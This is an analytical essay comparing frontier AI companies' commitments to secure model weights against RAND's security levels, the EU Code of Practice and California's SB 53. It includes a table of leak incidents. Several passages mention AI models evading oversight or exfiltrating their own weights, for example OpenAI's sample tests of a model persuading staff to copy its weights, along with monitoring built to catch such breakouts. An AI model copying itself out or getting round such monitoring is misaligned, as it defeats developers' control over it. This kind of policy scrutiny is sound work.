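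The same reviewer welcomed SL2+ as a real improvement, particularly against insiders, and wrote that Google "commits to" the higher standard, but the framework's wording does not amount to a commitment. Google acknowledges in the framework that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis" and argues that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk. That is a reasonable defence of using judgement, but it does not address the complaint about who exercises it.

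### If other companies do not follow

In version 2.0, Google first tied the value of its security levels to other companies' behaviour. It wrote that the recommendations would be effective only "if the entire frontier AI field applies them" and would otherwise be of limited use to society. The announcement calls this a "collective-action problem". Google recommends SL4 for models that automate AI research but adds in the same sentence that the whole field "must" take it on, which it does for no other threshold.

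An example shows both the strength and the limits of the argument. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 49 per cent. If one company cuts its own risk to 5 per cent, that chance falls only to about 39 per cent. If all three do so, it falls to about 14 per cent. The benefit of acting alone would be smaller still if thieves who failed at the best-protected company moved on to another.

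But the argument is weakest when one company is ahead of its rivals. If only that company has the dangerous model, cutting its risk from 20 to 5 per cent reduces the total risk by the same amount, whatever its rivals do. Even if the lead lasts only a few months, a theft would spread the capability before competitors could have developed it.

The clause could be read as a call for common standards, which Google explicitly supports, or as a reason to hold back on security if those standards are never adopted. Google DeepMind does not say outright that it will wait for others, but the framework permits it to, since the levels are recommendations and "adequate" security may mean matching other companies.

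### If a model arrives before its security

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development if a model triggered the early warning tests before the right safeguards were ready. It could instead take additional steps, such as more precise testing, to ensure that no model crossed a threshold without appropriate security. This was the clearest statement of consequences in the four versions, but it had limited effect while Google had not decided what security was appropriate.

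Version 2.0 specified the security levels but weakened the consequence, saying that the response "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and later omit that sentence. Instead, their criteria for accepting a risk imply that Google should not develop or deploy a model further if it judges the security inadequate. Google does not explicitly say that it would stop training, restrict access to the existing weights or delete them. Anthropic's version 2.2 provided for all of these in some circumstances.

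Version 3.1 lets Google decide more of its safeguards later. Google says it may determine the specific safeguards "when a T/CCL is reached" (its abbreviation for either kind of threshold), based on the threats at that time. Waiting lets Google respond to new methods of attack, but it cannot rebuild a data centre or develop new hardware in the weeks before a release. RAND advised companies to start early on the measures that take longest. Google says it does apply some safeguards before models reach a threshold, "where appropriate".

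### What Google has reported about Gemini

By February 2025, Google had used the framework to evaluate its Gemini 2.0 models, so it had at least begun testing by its own deadline. On its *Frontier safety* web page, Google DeepMind directs readers to its safety reports for full evaluation results and mitigation plans. Readers would expect those reports to explain how it has applied the security levels.

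The most relevant report is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the thresholds for weapons and severe cyberattacks. The recommended security level for both is SL2+. Google also could not rule out that the model was approaching the lower threshold for evading oversight. It says in the summary, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it has implemented mitigations in response.

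The summary passage does not name a security level for the weights. The report's chapter on "Safety and Security Mitigations" has sections on training, safeguards while the model is answering, monitoring after launch, control of AI agents and access for trusted users, but none specifically on protecting weights. Argon may well have SL2+ security. But Google described the model as approaching the thresholds, not as having reached them, so even the recommendation may not strictly apply.

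Google gave a clearer answer for AI research, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although models were automating some parts of the work. By that assessment, Argon does not reach the threshold for SL3. Because of the 2025 rewording, Google looked only at how much its research had sped up, whereas version 2.0 would also have required it to assess how much the model *could* speed it up.

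Zvi welcomed the length of the 217-page report, but found that it often focused on the wrong details and that Google kept its description of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. He was also uneasy that all three leading companies were moving towards overall judgements. He considered their decisions reasonable so far, but complained that "no one is willing to commit to anything". Google said it made the report longer because managing these risks requires more transparency and accountability to the public. The report also included results from independent outside testers, which partly addresses the GovAI reviewer's criticism, but the testers' listed work covered dangerous capabilities and not the security of the weights.

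Google has since announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, designed for software engineering and cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that a limited group of cyber defenders will get access first. This applies Google's argument that defenders can use capable models to limit the damage from attackers. The safeguards the article describes cover the model's training, misuse through the service, malicious instructions hidden in documents, and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

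Restricting access this way makes it more important to secure the weights, since theft may be the easiest way for an attacker to get the model. Carbon scored 88.2 per cent on an external test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8 per cent on another of determining whether attackers could exploit them. Google says these evaluations ran without guardrails, which is roughly how a thief would use the model.

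## How did OpenAI's security requirements change?

OpenAI was the second of the three companies to publish a framework, releasing its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. To prevent exfiltration, it promised security "appropriately tailored" to any model with a high or critical level of risk. In version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI replaced this promise with a longer list of required practices. OpenAI did not commit to stopping a particular grade of attacker in either version.

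### The Beta of December 2023

OpenAI planned to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. It would rate each model twice in each category, once without safeguards to determine how well it had to protect the weights, and once with them to determine whether it could release the model. For example, a model that could help a novice make a weapon might refuse such requests reliably enough to rate only medium with its safeguards on. OpenAI could release that model but would still have to protect its weights as those of a high-risk model, because a thief could remove the refusals.

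The security requirement applied once a model reached a high rating in any category, or once OpenAI forecast that it would. OpenAI listed three things that it "might require":

- limiting access to a named group of people, with a strict approval process, for know-how as well as weights;
- running the model only in restricted environments with strong technical controls;
- giving information security controls a higher priority.

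An outsider with access to OpenAI's records could check the first of these, but the last could mean almost anything. Because of the word "might", OpenAI could also have left out all three without breaking its promise, as long as its Security team judged the protection good enough. The same team would both put the controls in place and assess them.

OpenAI came closest to naming attackers in two invented scenarios at the end of the Beta. In one, a model reaches high risk in persuasion, and OpenAI has to prevent theft by "relevant actors", probably including foreign disinformation groups. In the other, OpenAI forecasts critical risk in cybersecurity and prepares for "all newly relevant actors", without saying who they are. Basing security on the relevant actors could have led to a demanding standard, since OpenAI elsewhere gives Russian disinformation groups as an example of "potentially state"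 actors. But the scenarios were only illustrations, and OpenAI left them out of version 2.

The Beta also covered theft by the model itself. A model would count as critical in autonomy if it could copy itself out "under current prevailing security", so OpenAI could keep a model below that part of the threshold by improving its defences. The Beta's sample tests included persuading employees to copy weights to a new location and breaking through any important layer of defence around the model's own weights.

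### The High security standard in version 2

In version 2, OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings and kept only High and Critical. In an appendix, OpenAI set out security practices that it "will require" for High models, in six groups:

- **Threat modelling.** OpenAI works out how outsiders and insiders could reach or misuse a model, and uses the results to decide where it needs controls.
- **Defence in depth.** Several barriers overlap, including data-centre security, separate networks, isolated workloads and encryption.
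- **Access management.** Employees get only the access their jobs require, log in from managed devices with more than one proof of identity, and leave a record.
- **Development and supply chain.** OpenAI reviews its code, vets its suppliers, and has more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure.
- **Operations.** Staff are on call at all hours, fix known flaws, run test attacks and reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
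- **Auditing.** Outside auditors regularly check the controls, and OpenAI publishes a summary of the findings.

This is much more detailed than the Beta, and it adds outside security audits. But the standard is less firm than "will require" suggests. It appears in an appendix of "illustrative" examples, and OpenAI warns readers not to treat these as a definitive list of what it will apply. Few of the practices have a measurable minimum. OpenAI has to limit access "strictly", but it does not say to how many people, and access only "may require additional approvals". The ASL-3 controls that Anthropic described a month later included a second person's approval as a standard part of getting access to the weights.

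The security part of the appendix never mentions weights or exfiltration, although the requirement's only purpose in the Beta was to prevent exfiltration. OpenAI now describes the aim as protection against "external and internal adversaries". The practices would help protect weights, and OpenAI presumably meant them to, but an auditor could check all six groups of practices while looking mostly at customer data and office systems. OpenAI did not include this rewording in its list of twelve key changes in version 2.

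#### Which attackers does it cover?

Version 2 came out almost a year after RAND's final report and two months after Google adopted RAND's levels, but OpenAI did not use the levels or the grades of attacker. It said its practices align with established general information security frameworks, and named four: ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security; SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a company's controls; NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of controls; and FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. These are useful because auditors know them well, but none was written to measure how well an AI company could protect its weights from a criminal syndicate. The two government schemes also have low, moderate and high grades, and OpenAI did not say which it meant.

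In a rough comparison with RAND's benchmarks, the High standard contains most of SL1's basics, such as multi-factor authentication and limited access. It also includes some SL2 measures, such as outside reviews and bug bounties, and a few from SL3, such as vetting suppliers. It does not require OpenAI to keep the weights on a few monitored systems, give researchers software that prevents copying, or run a dedicated insider threat programme. OpenAI may do all of these, but the text does not establish that a High model has SL2 security, let alone SL3.

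Read literally, OpenAI's phrase "external and internal adversaries" is broader than Anthropic's list of attackers, because it includes everyone from a dishonest engineer to the most capable state. But OpenAI says only that it designs its practices to protect against these adversaries, which is much weaker than saying that they would probably fail. The lack of exclusions also makes changes harder to see. When Anthropic dropped its promise to stop engineers with access to weights, it had to edit a public footnote, and critics noticed within days. OpenAI could make the same decision in its internal threat model without changing its framework.

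#### Who decides that the security is good enough?

OpenAI's staff compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a model could cause severe harm and matches each with security controls and other safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, reviews the report and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

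This is an improvement on letting the Security team assess its own work, but the advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The Beta required leadership to consult the board about the appointments, but version 2 does not. The group may ask outside experts for their opinion but does not have to.

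### What makes a model High?

A model needs the High security standard if it reaches the High threshold in any one of three categories. In biology and chemistry, it reaches the threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. In cybersecurity, it does so if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. In AI self-improvement, it does so if it has the same impact, relative to 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

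For self-improvement, security is the only safeguard that OpenAI requires at the High level. OpenAI reasons that large investments in security and safety research must be in place by the time a model reaches Critical, so it needs to have made significant progress on them by High. This fits RAND's advice to start early on whatever takes longest.

OpenAI also removed some of the triggers for stronger security when it dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. A high rating in either area would have required OpenAI to harden its security under the Beta, but version 2 does not automatically require this. OpenAI says it would strengthen safeguards against nuclear and radiological threats in consultation with the US government. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed a response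 from society as a whole. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond but denied that this "gets OpenAI off the hook". Google, by contrast, added a threshold for manipulation five months later and recommended SL2 for it.

The biological threshold changed too. In the Beta, a model was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. In version 2, the new threat must be "highly dangerous" to count, and a model that enables an expert to develop one is rated Critical. A model that helps an expert create a less dangerous new threat no longer needs High security unless it also helps novices. In cybersecurity, the threshold seems to have become easier to reach, because the targets now only have to be "reasonably hardened".

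#### Would the tests reveal what a thief could do?

OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, and treats the results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. But it adjusts the tests to the access it expects users to have, and says it would fine-tune a model "if the weights will be released". A thief can fine-tune a stolen model whether or not OpenAI meant to release it. If fine-tuning would push a model over the High threshold and OpenAI does not test for that, the model might not get the security meant to prevent its theft.

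The Beta was better on this point because OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. In version 2.2, Anthropic likewise told testers to assume that the weights could be stolen.

The thresholds are open to interpretation. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch pointed out that the biological threshold could mean helping 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. It also called the cybersecurity threshold vague and noted that a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. Such a model would be well worth stealing, but version 2's wording might not require High security for it.

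### What if a rival has weaker safeguards?

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other company and share information to show that it is.

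It is unclear whether this clause applies to weight security. OpenAI defines "safeguards" in one passage as "safety and security controls", which suggests it does. But its table of thresholds lists security controls and safeguards against misuse as separate requirements, which suggests it might not.

If the clause does cover security, it makes most sense when a rival publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model. Stealing OpenAI's version would then add little to what anyone could already download. But any security is more protective than publication, so the condition that OpenAI stay "more protective" would be almost meaningless, and only the condition about overall risk would limit what OpenAI could do.

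The comparison is harder when the rival keeps its weights private, because companies publish little about their security and OpenAI would struggle to confirm that a competitor's was weaker. A rival's poor safeguards against misuse would not justify weaker security at OpenAI either, since a company can ban customers who abuse its service but cannot recall stolen weights.

Still, OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Google's, which allow a company to call its security adequate if it matches what others do. OpenAI has to do better than the rival and announce the change. But it may be able to avoid the announcement. The advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a competitor's weak safeguards could affect an ordinary decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

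### The first models treated as High

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 on the same basis.

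Version 2 required OpenAI to publish information about such models' safeguards at release, though OpenAI could redact or summarise it to protect intellectual property or safety.

The High security standard is the same in every category, so it required no better weight security for GPT-5.3-Codex than for ChatGPT agent. But the two models might attract different thieves. A criminal gang has an obvious commercial use for a model that automates hacking, and much less use for one that helps make a pathogen. OpenAI could have accounted for this difference by using RAND's levels or the Beta's "relevant actors". The cybersecurity category has an extra requirement, but it concerns safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company.

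Press reports in July 2025 also described tighter internal security at OpenAI. Such measures can protect weights regardless of what the framework requires, but version 2 would not have obliged OpenAI to announce it if the company later relaxed them.

#### A more concrete description in 2026

OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties. However, the newer document is more concrete about protecting weights. In it, OpenAI says it encrypts weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access with measures such as approval by more than one person. It also says it limits how fast staff can query a model's parameters through an interface, screens employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and by default restricts what running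 models can send out.

These measures come closer to RAND's SL3 than anything in version 2. OpenAI describes them as mitigations it implements, and California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so these statements may carry more legal weight than the older appendix. But OpenAI gives no figures, such as how much outgoing data it allows. It also specifies "unreleased" weights, which could mean all weights that the public cannot download or only those of models not yet on sale. The first reading is more likely, since the second would leave out most of the models that thieves know about.

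| | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the security | High or critical risk in any of four categories | High capability in any of three categories | The legal definitions of a frontier model |
| Stated aim | Prevent exfiltration | Protect against external and internal adversaries | Protect weights and other assets from unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise |
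| Approval for access | Strict approval process, as a possible measure | Additional approvals "may" apply | Approval by more than one person |
| Limits on outgoing data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Restricted by default where models run |
| Attackers | "Relevant actors", with foreign disinformation groups as an example | "External and internal adversaries" | Insiders, with no grade for outside attackers |
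| RAND level | None | None | None |

### Changes since August 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by late November 2026. Much of the existing framework dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company contains and monitors models from training to release, but it is not a new version of the framework. The written standard for High models is therefore still the one from April 2025.

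OpenAI's security practice has changed much faster than the text of its safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company began introducing stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models while developing Astra, which it later rated Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reduced permanent access privileges, removed potentially vulnerable shared services, and tightened security on the networks where it trains and tests models. The work caused significant costs and delays to research.

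Many of these measures are meant to stop models from breaking out, but they can also hinder thieves. For instance, a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do less if the account has fewer permanent privileges. The new monitoring examines what models do with tools and looks for signs such as data theft, so it might catch a model copying weights, but not necessarily an engineer copying them by hand.

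OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a concern. If the concern is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The two steps can take an hour in total, which is quick for corporate security, but a thief with a connection of about 556 megabytes per second could copy a two-terabyte model in that time. This kind of monitoring therefore also depends on limits on outgoing data.

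### Can outsiders check the High standard?

The standard is too vague to tell whether some practices would breach it. OpenAI would clearly breach it by cancelling its outside audits or letting employees log in with only a password. It is much harder to say whether OpenAI would breach it by giving 2,000 people access to the weights, or by having defences that a well-funded criminal group could defeat. ailabwatch found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse, and the same is true of its security controls.

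OpenAI has good reasons to keep some details private. A thief could use a list of its monitoring tools, or of systems that do not yet meet a new rule, to find weak points. A detailed public standard can also commit a company to methods that become outdated, a problem Anthropic cited when it called its earlier lists too rigid. Finally, if a company admits that it cannot stop state attackers, it may encourage them to try.

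These reasons apply much less to what the security is meant to achieve than to how it works. Anthropic has disclosed which attackers it does not expect to stop, and Google has published a recommended security level for most of its thresholds. A capable thief would learn little from either disclosure about how to get in. OpenAI could make its High standard easier to check by publishing the kind of information below.

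| Subject | Could publish | Could keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | The grades of attacker and kinds of insider the security should stop, and those it leaves out | The attacks OpenAI considers most likely to succeed |
| Access | Roughly how many people can reach the weights, and whether anyone can do so alone | Names, jobs and systems |
| Outgoing data | Whether a limit covers every copy of the weights | The exact limits and what sets off an alarm |
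| Outside tests | Who carried them out, when, what they covered and whether they reached the weights | Flaws that OpenAI has not fixed |
| Exceptions | How many affect systems that hold weights, and whether the number is falling | Where they are |

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to publish summaries of security findings, fixes and important measurements from its audits. A certificate showing that OpenAI passed a general audit would not be an adequate substitute, because it would not show what the auditors found or whether they tried to steal a model.

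## How did RAND's levels spread through the industry?

RAND's work on weight security influenced company policy before RAND published it. Anthropic drew on it in September 2023, Google DeepMind adopted the numbered levels in February 2025, and a draft European code appears to have set one of those levels as a minimum soon afterwards. Most companies, however, never used the numbers and wrote their own standards, borrowing some of RAND's measures or its way of describing attackers.

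### Anthropic and the unpublished report

Anthropic consulted Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's report, when it developed the ASL-3 security measures in version 1.0 of its policy. It based the policy's appendix on their forthcoming work. RAND later put several of the appendix's main measures, such as centralising weights and searching the premises, at SL2 or SL3.

The two scales also roughly match. Anthropic intended ASL-2 to stop opportunistic attackers, as SL2 does. It intended ASL-3 to stop non-state attackers, as SL3 does, and to add some defence against states. It wrote the appendix as advice to the industry, setting out what "labs should" do at each level. AI companies may also have influenced RAND's levels. More than half of the experts RAND interviewed were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, so SL3 could partly reflect what those companies already considered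 practical.

Anthropic promised that once RAND's report was out, it would publish two fuller lists of the measures it had implemented, one for ASL-2 and one for ASL-3. It kept this promise only in part. Its ASL-3 plan of October 2024 has 17 groups of controls and is longer and more specific than the 2023 appendix, but it mixes controls already in place with others that Anthropic only planned. In its activation report of May 2025, Anthropic described only a few of its more than 100 new controls. It does not appear to have published a comparable list for ASL-2.

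Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy listed RAND's report among the guidance that the company would follow "where appropriate", so Anthropic could leave out any measure it judged inappropriate without breaching the policy. Anthropic loosened its link to the report even though the final version was now public and had numbered levels that it could have adopted. If Anthropic had committed to SL3 by name, it would have found the May 2025 change much harder to describe as minor, because RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop.

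### What the other developers borrowed

The most convenient guide to the other frameworks is METR's comparison, last updated on 9 December 2025. It quotes each developer on weight security, but the excerpts are short and can mislead. The Anthropic excerpt includes "internal employees" in the list of attackers in scope but omits the footnote that excludes employees with access to the relevant systems. It also omits the reference to RAND's report. The excerpts from Google DeepMind and OpenAI match those companies' frameworks.

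In the table, "none" means that METR quotes no RAND level from that company, though the company's framework may still mention RAND. The entries describe the framework versions current in December 2025.

| Company | RAND level named | Models covered | How binding the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SL2, SL3 and SL4 (SL2+ replaced SL2 in April 2026) | Models that reach misuse or AI research thresholds | Recommendation |
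| Magic | None, but cites RAND's report | Models proficient in the dangerous areas it lists | Obligation to take measures "based on" the report |
| Anthropic | None, but lists RAND's report as guidance | Models that need ASL-3 | Reference |
| OpenAI | None | Models that reach a High threshold | Obligation to follow its own list of practices |
| Microsoft | None | High-risk and critical-risk models | Obligation at high risk, mostly a plan at critical risk |
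| Meta | None | High-risk and critical-risk models; at moderate risk it depends on the release | Obligation, limited by feasibility and cost at critical risk |
| Amazon | None | Models that reach a critical threshold | Obligation to take its own measures |
| G42 | None; has its own levels 1 to 4 | Models at each of its capability thresholds | Its own standard |
| xAI | None | No threshold given | Statement about its present security |
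| NVIDIA | None | Models with frontier capabilities, before release | Obligation to restrict access "initially" |
| Cohere | None | All its models | Description of its present controls |
| Naver | None | No weight security measures | None |

Google DeepMind is therefore the only one of the twelve companies that METR shows using RAND's numbers, and it uses them as recommendations. None of the quoted passages requires a company to reach a RAND level.

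Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, says it will implement RAND-based measures once it sees evidence that its models are proficient in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. These measures would make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors and "eventually" for states, though Magic gives no date or capability at which the protection would extend to states. RAND's recommendations range from ordinary login security to isolated networks, so a company could base its measures on them and end up at almost any level.

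Microsoft sets requirements that resemble RAND's levels but doesn't use their numbers. It promises to protect high-risk models with measures "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is very nearly RAND's definition of SL3. For critical-risk models, it says its requirements "will likely include" hardened workstations that resist tampering and physical limits on outgoing data. RAND places such limits at SL4, and Google placed similar workstations at about the same level, which suggests that Microsoft is aiming for roughly SL4. But Microsoft says it still needs to develop its security practices for critical-risk models.

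xAI makes a bolder claim, that its security is already "sufficient to prevent" theft by "a motivated non-state actor". RAND says only that an SL3 system would *likely* thwart such attackers. A lone professional hacker and a well-funded criminal syndicate could each be a motivated non-state actor, so xAI's sentence could describe anything from SL2 to something stronger than SL3.

G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, wrote its own scale. Its second level should make theft "highly unlikely" even for state-sponsored groups, whereas RAND's SL2 covers only lone professionals and other opportunistic attackers. Its third and fourth levels are hard to tell apart, because both should withstand concerted attempts with state support. Only the third mentions theft of key algorithmic secrets, so as written the top level covers slightly less than the one below it, though G42 presumably meant it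 to be stronger. Reliably withstanding concerted attempts with state support would require at least SL4 on RAND's scale, and SL5 if a leading state made the theft a top priority.

Meta bases its standard mainly on how many people have access. It limits high-risk models to a core research team and critical-risk models, the most dangerous category, to "a small number of experts". It promises to protect critical-risk models against theft only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It does not attach that condition to high-risk models.

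One advanced measure is not enough to meet a RAND level. Amazon, for example, says that its cloud hardware provides confidential computing throughout, which is one of the many measures RAND lists at SL4. Amazon may have some or all of the others, but it does not claim to meet SL4.

### SL3 in the European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risks", such as models helping with large cyberattacks. The EU's Code of Practice describes how to do this, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Independent experts wrote the Code in several drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, had a separate part on safety and security.

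The third draft appears to have made SL3 the minimum. The evidence is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from about April 2025 for an imaginary AI developer, which METR based mainly on the third draft. In the template's general section on security, the developer promises to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal", and to reach SL4 or SL5 where appropriate. It must implement SL4 once it can reasonably foresee attacks at OC4, the grade for ordinary state operations. RAND considers such operations routine for the most capable states, so a leading AI company could hardly argue that it did not foresee one. If the third draft contained the same condition, it would have required far more than any company had promised.

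The European Commission published the final text, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), on 10 July. Its security commitment, quoted in METR's comparison, calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" that keeps the risk from theft acceptable, but does not specify a RAND level. METR revised its template on 13 August to follow the final Code, and the new *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows the changes.

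| | Template of about April 2025 | Template of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Third draft | Final Code |
| General security goal | At least SL3 | The developer sets its own goal and names the attackers |
| Role of SL4 | Required once OC4 attacks are foreseeable | An example of industry best practice |
| Models that help with cyberattacks or weapons | SL3 | SL3 |
| Models that speed up AI research | SL4 or above | SL3 or above |

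METR wrote the requirements for particular kinds of model as illustrations, so only the general goal and the role of SL4 are useful evidence about the Code. The apparent cut in the security level for AI research is also hard to interpret, because METR widened that category. In April, it covered models that could replace entry-level researchers or roughly double the pace of an important kind of AI progress. In August, METR extended it to models that succeed half the time on machine learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours. A model could reach the new threshold much earlier, so a lower security level may be reasonable. METR noted in both versions that nobody had yet developed the measures for SL4 and above.

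#### Is the final Code weaker?

The final Code gives companies more discretion, within limits. According to METR's August template, a developer's security goal has to cover insiders, non-state outside attackers and any other attackers it expects. SL3 should stop the first two groups. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the appropriate measures depend on the goal but include protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the Code also covers physical security.

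The Code no longer has a way to measure how strong these defences must be. A regulator applying an SL3 minimum could have asked whether a company would probably stop a criminal syndicate of the size RAND describes. The final text lets a company name "criminals" and "insiders" in its goal while meaning only a lone hacker and a careless employee.

A regulator might still use RAND's levels to judge what is adequate. The European Commission's text says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "the state of the art". METR's template gives SL3 and SL4 as examples of best practice, and the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. On that reading, a company with a dangerous model would struggle to defend anything below SL3. But the company could dispute the reading, which would be much harder if the Code had named the level.

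The experts who drafted the chapter mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents* page. They may have had the RAND level in mind, but the remark is too general to tell. One good reason to leave the level out is that RAND is a private American organisation that can revise its report whenever it likes, so a European rule tied to the report could change with it or become outdated.

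METR's August template also exempts a developer from these security measures if all its models are less capable than some model that anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal its models.

Sources that compare companies with the Code may not use its final text. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches company documents to each safety and security measure in the third draft. The report is dated 11 July, a day after the final Code replaced that draft.

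### California's law names no level

In the passage METR quotes, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This requirement covers tampering and insiders as well as theft by outsiders, but it sets no minimum standard of protection and doesn't mention a RAND level. The law is a likely source for the word "unreleased" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

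RAND's levels could still enter through another part of the California law, which requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". METR notes this requirement in the 18 November version of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which added the law to the template. A company could cite RAND there, but it could also cite a general security standard such as ISO 27001. METR warns that it does not believe the November template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, so copying the template's security section does not imply METR's endorsement.

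### Why a shared scale appeals to companies

RAND's scale saves work, since a company the size of Magic could not easily repeat RAND's interviews and scoring. It also lets a company describe its security aims without revealing to thieves how its defences work.

A goal also stays current longer than a list of measures. Google DeepMind expects the concrete measures for each level to "evolve substantially", because researchers are still working out how to secure AI models.

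Finally, a shared scale lets people compare companies. Google argues that security must rise across the whole industry, but without a common measure, each company could claim to have done its part. Outside critics also use the levels to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a set of notes for grading AI companies, records that one framework does not set its security controls in line with RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4.

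### What a level loses without its benchmark

These advantages depend on everyone using the number to mean the same thing. Suppose two companies both claim SL3. One has two independent layers of security around its weights, a programme for detecting dishonest insiders, and an elite outside team that has access to its code and regularly attacks its systems. The other has good network security and believes criminals would fail. RAND's definition allows both claims, because it describes an outcome that nobody can observe until someone attempts a theft. Checking the second company against the benchmark would at least show that it lacks most of the measures RAND thought necessary, and the company would have to explain what it does instead.

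A company that cites only the level therefore gives outsiders little to check. RAND did not intend its benchmarks as a test of compliance, but a company could publish which of the measures it has in place and how it makes up for those it lacks.

Companies' own versions of the levels cause a different problem, because their "level 3" standards differ from RAND's and from each other, though a reader could reasonably assume that they match. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 has excluded insiders with access to the weights since May 2025. Google equated the third level of its 2024 scale with RAND's fourth, and G42's third level is meant to withstand thieves with state support.

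Google's SL2+ is even harder to place on RAND's scale. It keeps RAND's label but isn't tied to any of RAND's benchmarks or grades of attacker, so only Google can determine whether a system has reached it.

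## What prompted the upgrades?

There is little evidence that leaks and thefts drove the upgrades, although several came to light while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were writing and revising their frameworks. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights, meaning those of a leading model whose developer keeps them private. When the companies explained their revisions, they mostly cited their models' growing abilities, and the dates of several versions fit summits and new laws better than they fit any theft.

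### What got out

| When | Incident | What got out | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | An engineer, Linwei Ding, copies files from Google | Designs for AI chips and supercomputers | No |
| Early 2023 | A hacker enters OpenAI's internal messaging | Employees' discussions of its technology | No |
| March 2023 | Someone posts Meta's LLaMA online | A model Meta had shared with researchers | Yes |
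| January 2024 | Mistral confirms a leak | A model Mistral had shared with a customer | Yes |
| January 2025 | OpenAI suspects DeepSeek of distillation | Answers from OpenAI's models | No |
| September 2026 | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | Answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | No |
| October 2026 | Prosecutors charge an OpenAI employee over a hidden recording device | Possibly conversations; prosecutors allege an attempt | No |

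Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get them back. Whoever leaked them did not need to break into Meta's systems, because Meta had already sent out copies. The Mistral leak was similar, and the company's head blamed it on an employee of a customer with early access. Meta released its next model more openly, publishing the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone to download.

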